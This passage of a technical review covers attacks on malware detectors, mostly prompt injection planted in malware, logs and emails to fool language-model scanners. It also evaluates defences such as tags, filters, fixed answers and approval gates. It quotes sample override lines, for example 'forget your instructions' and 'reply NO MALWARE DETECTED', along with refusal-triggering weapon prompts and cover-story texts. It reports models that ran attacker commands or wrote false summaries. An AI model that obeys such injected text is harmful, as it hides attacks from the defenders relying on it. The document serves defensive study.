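| Gibert and colleagues | Overwriting 20% of the file, for 88% of test files | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Inserting, deleting or replacing 137 bytes, for the median file | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Giri and colleagues | Moving a short distance in feature space | 99.75% | 99.81% |

RS-Del makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes in each copy at random, and takes the detector's majority verdict across the copies. In the version shown in the table, each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion. If an attacker replaces 128 bytes, the chance that a given copy loses all of them is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%, and those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack. If the detector would have judged every copy of the original file malicious, it still judges at least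 about 53% of the copies malicious, so the majority verdict doesn't change. If it would have judged only 95% of the original copies malicious, the guaranteed share falls to about 48%, and the detector can't certify the file against a change of that size.

Deleting more bytes gives larger certificates but leaves the detector with less of the file to classify. At a deletion rate of 99.9%, the median certificate grew to 688 bytes while accuracy fell to 83.7%. RS-Del lost more accuracy on a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, where accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median certificate of only 68 bytes. Because RS-Del relies on a random sample of copies, its certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

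A change of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the first dataset. Huang and colleagues argue that a certificate covering so small a change is still useful, because 83% of the matches from a widely used set of signature rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. That comparison is more relevant to attacks on signatures than to attacks on learned detectors, which usually change thousands of bytes, according to Gibert and colleagues. RS-Del did provide some protection beyond its certificates, lowering the success rates of four of the six attacks that Huang and colleagues tried.

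Giri and colleagues' method, published in April 2026, doesn't appear to reduce accuracy, but its guarantee is much weaker. It makes 50 copies of a file's feature list, blanks out some groups of features in each copy, adds random noise to some of the others, and takes a vote. It uses the result to compute a radius, which is how far the list can supposedly move without changing the verdict. In their worked example, 90 votes out of 100 give a radius of 0.23. If a feature is a count, such as the number of text strings in a file, adding one string moves the list by 1, which is more than the radius allows unless the developers have rescaled the feature.

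The radius is also doubtful as a proof, because the formula comes from work on images, where researchers add noise to every feature, while Giri and colleagues add it to only a tenth of the features they keep. A small change to a feature without noise could push it past a decision tree's cut-off in most of the copies and reverse the vote.

Their experiments don't settle the matter either. They rewrote malware with a tool that changes a program's instructions but not its behaviour. Their ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it, and the voting version caught 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only after they added random noise to the feature lists of the rewritten programs. At the highest noise level, the ordinary detector caught 84.14% and the voting version 99.60%. But the voting version had trained on similar noise, and an attacker would choose changes that lower the detector's score instead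 of making them at random.

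## Text in malware written for language models to read

Adversarial training, monotone scores and certificates protect detectors that turn a file into numbers. Language models now do some of the detection too, and they read the text in a file much as an analyst would. An attacker can therefore add text for the model to read, such as a comment calling the code harmless, which has no effect when the program runs but may change the model's verdict.

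### The question and the file in one stream

When a company uses a language model to check a suspicious script, its software usually writes a short instruction, such as "You are a malware analyst. Is this file dangerous?", and pastes the script after it. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model can't reliably tell where the instruction ends and the file begins. If the file contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Attackers can exploit this weakness through indirect prompt injection, which is called indirect because they never talk to the model themselves.

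Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, compares this technique to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Software can put markers around the file, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions between them. But the model may still follow those instructions, and an attacker can add imitation markers to the file.

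Compiled programs can also carry such text. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes systems that extract the readable text from a program and send it to a model for triage, or to help an analyst understand what a function does. A sentence stored anywhere in the program may therefore reach the model.

Text written for a language model works differently from harmless features added to a numerical detector. EMBER's features include statistics about a file's text strings, so a sentence that calls the file safe changes a few numbers slightly, and a sentence of similar length that calls it dangerous has much the same effect. A language model responds to the sentence's meaning. The attacker doesn't need weights, a gradient or a surrogate model, and can write one sentence in the hope that it works on many models, but can't calculate its effect. Adding six help menus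 always lowers the toy detector's score by 3.6, whereas the same comment may make one language model less likely to flag a file and another more likely.

The attack easily meets Pierazzi and colleagues' condition that the malware must still work, because a comment never runs. It does poorly on their plausibility condition, because anyone who opens the file can see a message addressed to an AI.

### A false "harmless" verdict

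Fetterman, of Cisco's threat research group Talos, considers FRUITSHELL the first malware of this kind. It is a short script that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Assured (2025) lists it as publicly available, and Google has reported its use in real attacks. Two comment lines at the top tell language models that the file needs no analysis because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for doing so.

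In the 15 months after someone first submitted FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor of red teams, which attack an organisation, with its permission, to test its defences. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack. The copying shows that attackers think the text is worth including, but it is poor evidence that the text works, because copying two lines takes almost no effort and an attacker may never find out whether a model read them.

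In June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands uploaded another early example, a program called Skynet, to VirusTotal. It contained a message telling a language model to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the message when given the code and continued the analysis.

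Check Point thought the message was badly written and probably not close to working. The program was half-finished and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it anywhere, so it may have been an experiment or a joke. The test is good evidence that this message failed, but both models date from April 2025, and the result is little evidence of what a better-written message could do.

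A package on npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code, contained a similar message. The package posed as an extension of a popular tool for checking code, and one line contained an instruction to forget everything and accept that the code was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a user uploaded the package in February 2024 and that it had 18,988 downloads. Koi Security, the company that found the package, says the line triggered its detection. That is the only documented result, and the download count doesn't show that the line fooled any scanner.

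### An abandoned analysis

An attacker may also try to make the model stop its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a program that Apple had begun blocking in June 2026 with an update to its Mac malware protection. The program steals browser data, saved passwords and command histories, and lets its operator control the computer remotely. SentinelLABS has high confidence that it belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

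The program contains 38 fake system messages, totaling about 3.5 KB. Some are false reports that a login token has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing. Others are warnings about security flaws and suspicious findings in the analysis itself. None is an argument that the program is harmless. The formatting imitates the markers that analysis software might put around a file, so the messages can appear to come from that software instead of the malware. According to SentinelLABS, the aim is to make the model doubt its own session and then stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

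The number of messages and the imitation markers are strong evidence that the author wrote them for an automated analysis system. SentinelLABS didn't report testing the messages on a model, so there is no comparable evidence that they worked. No static engine on VirusTotal flagged the program on 23 June, but conventional engines can miss a new program for many reasons unrelated to the messages, and Apple's own rule recognised only that exact file.

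### A refusal

Many language models decline requests for help with weapons. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes an attempt to exploit this in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 used a script that downloads and installs further malware, and included a comment in it asking for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET concludes that the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

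UAC-0099 had reason to expect that its malware would be analysed. In other recent attacks, its malware checked whether common analysis tools were running on the computer. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) says that the group breaks into organisations and passes selected victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. This makes UAC-0099 an established attacker, unlike the unknown author of Skynet, but its experience doesn't show that this comment stopped a scanner.

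Cohen's test of a different sample, published in June 2026, shows that the method can work. The sample came from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. It opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapon systems, followed by a large block of disguised code. Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them:

| Model | How it was used | Result |
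|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Every method tried | Blocked |
| Gemini (Google) | Directly from other software | Blocked |
| Gemini (Google) | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI), DeepSeek, Qwen | Methods tried for each | Found the malware |

Cohen attributes the blocks to guardrails, separate safety systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs. In the blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model might not have helped, because the analysis was already heading toward the right conclusion.

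A refusal, like any unfinished analysis, lets the malware through only if the scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Cohen tested one sample, and notes that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Even so, the test is better evidence of success than there is for GuardBreaker itself.

Other attackers have tried the same approach. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes Hades, a campaign that mostly targets packages used in science and machine learning. ESET cites two reports on the wider campaign, one of text meant to trigger a refusal and another of an instruction to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. SentinelLABS mentions leaked Shai-Hulud code with a string intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from analysing it. The attackers seem to be trying several methods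 without knowing which will work.

The position of the text makes no difference if a guardrail checks the whole file at once. It can matter if an agent reads the file in order, because text at the top may stop the agent before it reaches any code. Cohen thinks this is why the Shai-Hulud sample began with the text.

### Filling the context window

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If the phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 repetitions would fill a 200,000-token window and leave no room for the script. The scanner might cut the file short, split it into parts or report an error.

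Socket, a company that checks open-source packages, says the same package also contained prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety rules, and disguised code. Its author was therefore trying to make scanners fail in at least three different ways. ESET describes the flooding as an attempt to get past a scanner, not a proven method. The flooding is also easy to spot, because software can detect and remove a phrase repeated thousands of times without understanding it, whereas ordinary program code is much harder to remove safely.

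### Cloudflare's experiment with 100 scripts

The largest detailed test of these methods began with a discovery by Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers. In March 2026, it found a script on its network that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers. The notices, written in several languages including Spanish, Croatian and Estonian, said that the script was legitimate. Scripts of this type were helping people run proxies, which relay internet traffic through another computer.

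Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes two experiments that followed. In the first, the researchers added similar notices to short pieces of code and made 2,700 requests to language models. The notices generally made the models more suspicious. The second experiment used 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive. 52 were for phishing, 35 for proxies, seven for hosting files and six for abusing video streaming. The researchers made 23 versions of each script, scattered between 1 and 1,000 comments through the code, and made 18,400 requests.

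The test covered seven unnamed models: three "frontier" models, their makers' most capable, and four faster, cheaper ones. The table shows the share of scripts each model classified as malicious.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
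| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Adding 20 comments barely changed the average detection rate across the seven models, from 68% to 67%, while adding 1,000 raised it to 75%. But two models changed much more than the average. Twenty comments made the first of the cheaper models miss about a quarter of the scripts it had caught without them, and 1,000 made the second catch many it had missed.

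Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of the file the comments took up:

| Comments as a share of the file | Verdicts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Seven models judging 100 scripts once each would give only 700 verdicts, so the 789 in the first row seems to include repeat runs or another model. Cloudflare calls the group under 1% the "bypass zone" and suggests that a few comments influence a model without looking suspicious. It treats a share above 25% as a sign of fraud that models easily detect.

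The sizes of the scripts suggest a simpler explanation for much of this pattern:

| Size of script | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

If 20 comments take up 10 KB, they make up a third of the file when the original script is 20 KB, but only about 0.25% when it is 4 MB. The group under 1% therefore contains a disproportionate number of large scripts, which the models usually missed even without added comments. Excluding the 36 smallest scripts, the average detection rate before comments were added was about 51%, slightly below the 53.3% that Cloudflare found in its bypass zone.

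The same problem affects the high rates. Scripts in which comments take up more than a quarter of the file are probably mostly small, and the models caught 94 to 100% of scripts under 500 KB without comments. In the size table, the differences in detection rate between the same scripts with and without comments range from a fall of about seven points, in a group of only three scripts, to a rise of about five.

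### Why size mattered more than persuasion

Script size affected the results far more than the comments did on average. One reason is that the models often didn't receive the whole file. Their input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could take a full script over 3 MB. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to make them fit, and may have cut out the malicious lines in some of them.

Cloudflare says models also missed malicious code that fit within their input limit. In one example, code that sent stolen data through the Telegram messaging service sat among thousands of lines from ordinary software libraries. PhantomCall exploited a similar weakness by adding so many harmless functions to a program that the average looked safe. A language model can overlook a few lines in a very long file, even though it doesn't compute a simple average.

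A false comment does not hide the malicious code, so a model can compare the claim with what the code does. The comment is also unusual enough to attract attention. A large library hides the code and looks normal because many legitimate scripts include it.

However, the experiment tested size less directly than it tested comments. The researchers added comments to the same scripts but didn't add libraries to small scripts to see whether detection fell. The 33 largest scripts may also differ from the others in what they do. An abusive proxy, for example, may be harder to recognise than a fake login page of the same length. The gap is so large that truncation and dilution probably explain much of it, but the experiment didn't measure how much.

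The experiment also included no harmless scripts, so it could not measure false positive rates. These rates matter most for the cheaper model that caught 90% of the scripts without comments. Even if it caught all 67 scripts up to 3 MB, it must also have flagged about 23 of the 33 larger ones, although its 376 KB limit meant that it processed at most an eighth of each. It may have found real evidence in that part, or it may have tended to label any incomplete script malicious. If it simply flagged scripts too readily, the comments reduced that tendency and did not hide any evidence it had found.

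The language of the comments had smaller and less consistent effects. With 1,000 comments, switching from English to Russian raised one model's detection rate from 68% to 82%, and its output described the Russian text as a sign of social engineering. Most other differences were only a few scripts out of 100. Estonian comments raised detection in two models and lowered it in the other five.

With 1,000 comments or more, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of a verdict in the required format. Cloudflare excluded these answers from the figures on comment share. If a product lets a file through when it can't read the model's answer, such answers could be as useful to an attacker as a false "harmless" verdict.

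### What Talos counted and tested

Talos used its search tool, CAIRN, to look for this kind of text in many malware samples. CAIRN uses information about files that others have already collected, so Talos doesn't have to download or run the files. Help Net Security says CAIRN looks for traces such as embedded prompts, the addresses of AI services and text written to fool AI scanners.

Fetterman reports 84 samples from January 2025 to July 2026, in four families called FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. That is far fewer than the tens of millions of malicious files that antivirus companies find in a year, but the count isn't an estimate of how common the method is. It covers only confirmed samples in these families, and CAIRN can find only text that its searches recognise.

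Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, says the samples range in sophistication from simple comments to "template spraying", which is designed to trick particular language models. MANTLEMAZE also exploits flawed drivers to turn off security software from inside the core of the operating system. An attacker who can do that can add a message to an AI scanner with little extra effort.

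In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux's summary applies that figure to these techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it only for the best ones, so an ordinary attempt would presumably succeed less often. The result is still much more worrying than the failure of Skynet's message a year earlier, because an attacker who sends malware to a thousand companies needs the text to work at only some of them.

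The share of malware with such text that gets past a company's defences can differ from the 35% success rate per run. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a scanner might analyse a file several times. If it runs the model three times and each run has an independent 35% chance of failing, all three fail only about 4% of the time (0.35³). In practice, text that fools a model once is likely to fool it again, so repeated runs would help less than this. Results also depend heavily on the scanner. In Cohen's test, one file stopped every Claude setup and none of the ChatGPT ones.

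A success rate is also hard to interpret without results for the same malware with the text removed. Cloudflare's models missed about a third of the scripts that had no comments. If researchers attributed every missed script that contained a comment to the comment, they would greatly exaggerate its effect.

### Whether readable text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that text written for a language model must "always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". An attacker can keep malicious code encrypted until it runs, but the text has to be legible when the model reads it, so a simpler program can read it too. Cadieux therefore recommends treating instructions addressed to analysis systems as a warning sign.

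This works well against attackers who copy each other. A rule that matched FRUITSHELL's comment would also have caught the nine scripts that reused it, and Koi Security caught the npm package by its message. The text gave defenders evidence they wouldn't otherwise have had. Cloudflare's results show the same effect in a language model. The second of the cheaper models' detection rate rose from 65% to 91% with 1,000 comments, so it must have flagged some very large scripts it had previously missed.

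But a rule that looks for orders to AI systems could miss text that isn't phrased as an order. The messages in macOS.Gaslight look like error reports, GuardBreaker's comment asks for help with a weapon, and "You're absolutely right!" contains no instruction, so the rule could miss all three. Attackers can also reword or translate a message, as they already did with the notices on Cloudflare's network. A detector would then have to identify the text's purpose, which may require another language model that the same text could fool.

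The text doesn't have to be readable until it reaches the model, which may be after a filter has scanned the file. Skynet encrypted most of its other strings. If an attacker encrypts the message too, a scan of the original file won't find it, but an AI agent that decrypts the program's strings during its analysis will read it. Many language models can also decode simple encodings by themselves. A filter therefore has to check everything the model receives, including tool output, and look for encoded text.

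Harmless files can contain similar text. Security articles quote these messages, test files imitate them, and many software projects include instructions for AI coding assistants. Malicious messages are probably so rare that most alarms from a rule that flags such text would be false, even at a low false positive rate. The rule could still be useful as one piece of evidence, but a company that blocked every flagged file would block a lot of legitimate software.

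Fetterman's argument also doesn't cover the large scripts in Cloudflare's test. The models missed most of them before the researchers added any comments. The text that hid the malicious code was mostly ordinary library code, so a rule that flagged it would also flag the many legitimate programs that use the same libraries.

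## Attacker-written logs and emails, and defences for language-model analysts

An attacker can also reach a language model without sending a file. Companies use these models to sort alerts, summarise logs and check emails, and outsiders write much of that text. When somebody requests a web page, the server logs the time, the network address the request came from, the page address and the name of the visitor's browser. The visitor's software can put almost any text in the last two. When a login fails, the server also logs the username the visitor tried.

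An intruder can write to a company's logs without having an account there, and blocking the intruder doesn't remove the text. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes laboratory demonstrations of this. In one, a security product blocked a malicious request but logged its text, which an AI agent could read later. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, like the comments in malware.

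### False details in a summary

In September 2025, LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* described how text in logs could make a language model change the details of an attack, hide it or invent one. One test used failed Windows logins. A LevelBlue consultant entered 240 characters as the username and domain, and Windows logged them all, although the documented limit for a username is 20.

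The consultant used this space to tell a model to change two details of a login. The model's summary then named a payroll computer unrelated to the login and gave a false source address. An analyst who believed the summary might investigate the payroll department while the real attack continued elsewhere. LevelBlue says Microsoft decided the long fields didn't need an immediate fix. The test used one unnamed model with a short prompt and no defences, so it shows the attack is possible but not how often it works.

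Researchers at the security company Tenable found the same weakness in a real product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to customers. *The Trifecta* describes how they put text in the browser-name field of a request to a test system. When a user asked the assistant to explain the resulting log entry, its summary contained the researchers' phishing link. The user could see the injected text only by opening an extra panel.

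Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Google fixed the vulnerability by March 2025. Log summaries no longer contain clickable links. That makes phishing harder, but it wouldn't stop injected text from changing the rest of a summary.

### How often injected log text works

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They generated logs of attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing, then added text to one field that an attacker could control. They tried four kinds of text:

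- an order to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign
- a false claim of authority, such as a note saying that a security administrator has approved the entry
- imitated formatting, such as a fake marker for the end of the log, followed by a fake verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. Every test used 120 malicious logs with injected text and 80 harmless logs without it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded without a defence.

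| Injected text | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Imitation of encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacker succeeded on labels if the model called a malicious log benign, and on responses if the model recommended doing nothing or advised against escalating the case. The attacker succeeded on summaries if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the attack or ended with a false benign judgment.

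Plain orders never produced a false label, probably because developers have trained models to resist phrases like "ignore previous instructions". False claims of authority hid 82 of the 120 malicious logs. Such a claim gives the model a reason to reach the wrong verdict, and real administrators sometimes approve activity that looks suspicious.

Summaries did worst because the model has to make more decisions, such as which facts matter, what to leave out and how certain to sound. Injected text can affect each one. In one example, a log contained an obvious SQL injection attack, but the model described it as routine traffic after reading a fake end marker and verdict. Pandey and Bhujang found that the distorted summaries rarely gave an explicit "benign" label. Most left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so software that checks only for false labels would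 miss them.

The study doesn't report how well the model summarised malicious logs without injected text, so some of the bad summaries might have been bad anyway. But the model could evidently describe these attacks, because the imitation of encoded data never distorted a summary. The fake formatting must therefore have caused most of the 96%.

### Three simple defences

Pandey and Bhujang then tested three defences. The first puts tags around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. The second adds a filter that removes suspicious keywords. The third uses the tags without the filter and limits the model to a fixed set of answers. The table gives the average success rate over all four kinds of text and all three tasks, and then the success rate of the best attack on each task.

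| Defence | Average | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed answers had the lowest average, but the averages make all the defences look better than they are because they include the two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. An attacker would choose one that works. Against the best attack on each task, fixed answers did about as well as the filter on summaries and responses, but worse on labels.

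Limiting the answers even made some attacks more successful. False authority hid 15% of malicious logs when the defence used tags alone, and 33% when it also fixed the answers. Its success rate on recommended responses also rose, from 11% to 20%, although it fell from 44% to 24% on summaries. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, so it can't prevent the claim from influencing the verdict. They suggest, but didn't test, that this influence more often leads the model to answer "benign" when it has few answers to choose from. The improvement in summaries is easier to explain, because a fixed format leaves less room to omit or soften the facts.

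These percentages may not apply to current products, since the study used one small, older model and synthetic logs. Such findings can also become outdated quickly. Pandey and Bhujang's simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that plain orders would hide 92% of malicious logs from an undefended model, but the actual figure was zero. Real log systems may also shorten or alter a field before a model reads it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the 2026 DEF CON security conference, describes tests of which attacker-written fields get through a production system intact.

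### Cover stories against newer models

In November 2026, Canale tested two newer Google models on alerts from the simulated company network. Fixed orders again had almost no effect. Even when every field an attacker could write contained such an order, the cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, closed only one case because of the text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

Canale then used a language model as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for a field, checked whether the model under attack closed the case, and tried again if it didn't. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a program name that mentioned an approved debugging session, or a request for emergency access that cited a maintenance ticket.

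| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any added text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Share of the rest closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |

Both models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A cover story doesn't break that rule, because it is a false statement of fact rather than an instruction, and the model still has to assess whether the statement is true.

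The result for Gemini 4 comes from only four cases. Canale found that about 10% of verdicts changed between runs for reasons unrelated to injected text, so chance may explain some of the four. The attacker also saw each verdict, which real intruders often can't. The study is still good evidence that cover stories are more dangerous than orders.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) found the same pattern in phishing websites. The researchers added 25 different messages to imitation login pages, in eight places on each page. The most effective messages described the page as part of a university course, research project or security training. With a simple prompt, GPT-5 flagged every page without injected text but missed 58% of the pages that had one of these messages.

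### Hidden text in phishing emails

Phishing emails sometimes contain hidden text that makes no claim about the email. Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes two examples that the email security company Sublime Security found in 2026. A fake warning about cloud storage contained text from a real Adidas newsletter in size-zero font. A fake health-insurance notice contained a passage from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The text would be invisible to recipients but not to software that reads the email's code.

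This is a new version of the good-word attack on spam filters. Unlike those filters, a language model can detect that a romance novel has nothing to do with health insurance. Sublime's AI analyst did so, and described the story as an attempt to get past spam filters.

Sublime caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but said he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen unique examples that week. Sublime sells email protection and knows more about the emails it catches than the ones it misses, so its experience isn't strong evidence that the method fails everywhere. Bertiger and Wescott say that orders to ignore instructions make up less than 1% of what they see.

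In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a phishing campaign that was closer to a conventional prompt injection. Below a large blank space, the emails contained text disguised as data about the user's browser tabs. Part of this text was written in the first person, as if by an AI assistant saying it would ignore any embedded instructions. Sublime flagged these emails too.

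### Marking untrusted text

None of the defences against prompt injection is dependable on its own. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites research in which attackers adapted to each of eight defences and got past them all.

Marking untrusted text is meant to stop a model from obeying it. Koide and colleagues put markers around each web page and told the model to ignore any instructions between them. The markers had unpredictable names so that an attacker couldn't easily imitate them. The researchers also gave the model a list of real web addresses for well-known brands and checked the format of its answers. The table shows how often injected text succeeded and how often the defended detectors flagged harmless sites.

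| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Combined defence | False positive rate with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 3.6% |

In the controlled test, the defence nearly eliminated failures in GPT-5, but the other models remained vulnerable. Gemma 3 improved but raised many more false alarms than it had with a simple prompt, when its false positive rate was only 6.5%. On copies of 25 real phishing pages, GPT-5's failure rate was still 8.9%, down from 52.0%, so the controlled test probably made the defence look somewhat better than it is. All these figures are for the measures combined, so the markers' contribution can't be determined from them.

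Marking works best if the software also records who wrote each piece of text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes an AI system for investigating intrusions in cloud storage. The system would separate fields that the cloud provider fills in from those a visitor can write. The model would receive a visitor's text only in a shortened and marked form, and the software that links related events would not use that text. The prototype implements this separation only in the linking step. Even a complete version would pass a visitor's cover story to the model, though clearly marked as the visitor's text.

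### Filtering the text

A filter is meant to remove injected text before the model reads it. Shah tested commercial filters on 32 injections placed in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same injections outside the logs. The surrounding times, error codes and service names apparently made the injections look like normal repair instructions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports similar results from a study of AI agents that run computer systems. Poisoned system data manipulated the agents in 90% of attempts on average and got past three filters.

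Another approach cleans data according to its structure instead of looking for suspicious phrases. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of cleaning blocked attacks through system data without harming the agents' normal work. For example, software could replace every unknown username with a code such as "user 14" and keep the time, source and number of attempts, so a message an attacker put in a username would never reach the model. But this doesn't work when the text itself is the evidence. An SQL injection attack may be visible only in the page address, and a filter that replaces the address hides the attack.

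Emails are easier to check, because a filter can compare what the software reads with what the recipient sees. Forcepoint's *HTML payload hijacks email summarizer* recommends giving the model only the visible text and checking separately for hidden text. This would have removed the Adidas newsletter. It can't remove a false statement that the recipient can also read. Some legitimate newsletters also contain hidden text, such as the preview line that appears in an inbox.

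### Fixed answer formats

A fixed format can stop an attacker from adding a phishing link or a long false explanation to a model's answer, and it lets software detect a broken or incomplete answer. The answer can still be wrong, as Pandey and Bhujang's results for labels show.

Koide and colleagues found the same with even simpler tasks. They added faint text to screenshots of 40 pages that requested login details, then asked models a yes-or-no question: whether the page requested them. GPT-5 gave a wrong or unusable answer for 20% of the pages. In a system with several steps, a wrong answer may prevent later steps from recognising the page as phishing.

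### Keeping the model's answer separate from the action

Injected text does more damage if the model that reads it can also run commands. Shah gave eight models access to poisoned logs and to simulated tools for repairing cloud systems. A model's first dangerous command was exactly the attacker's in between 0% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When Shah told the models to investigate but not repair anything, most almost never ran the commands, but Llama still did 30.0% of the time.

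Recognising an injection didn't always make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the injected text in 72% of attempts and never copied the attacker's command, but in 19% it ran a different dangerous command. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from an injected command, then ran the rest. Shah therefore recommends giving such a model read-only access or requiring a person to approve every change. These limits also make sense without an attacker, because Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of tests on logs with no injection.

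Ordinary software can also check a model's answer before the system acts on it. In *PocketAgents* (2026), a system of AI agents for network defence, fixed code rejects a report if it names a computer or account that isn't in the data the model received. This stops a model from acting on an invented address, but it might not have caught the false address in LevelBlue's test, which appeared in the log as part of the username. To catch that, the code would have to compare the model's answer with the field in which Windows itself recorded the source.

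Separating reading from acting doesn't help if the attacker needs only a false answer. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but it is still an action, so Canale tested a fixed policy that restricts it. The model can close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 90% and the alert's risk score, which other software computes, is below 0.9. This policy reduced the success rate of cover stories from 56% to 30% against flash-lite, and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. In a separate test on flash-lite, it also let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

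The risk score is the more reliable half of that policy. Small models that Canale trained for this job stated 90% confidence in every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped them from closing an alert. A cover story can mislead a model without making it uncertain, and may even make it more confident in a wrong verdict.

### Evidence for a harmless verdict

A system can also require evidence before a model closes an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system whose final model is told that finding no other signs of an attack isn't enough to close an alert. The evidence should either give a harmless explanation for the activity or show that the alert itself contains nothing suspicious, because a missed attack does much more harm than an unnecessary review. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model name the fields that support a benign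 verdict.

This rule stops a model from closing an alert just because it found nothing else. It is less useful against a cover story, which gives the model the explanation it needs. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an event that didn't exist, and most of the events they cited in real attacks belonged to the attack. They still closed many of those alerts, so citing real events doesn't show that a model understood them correctly.

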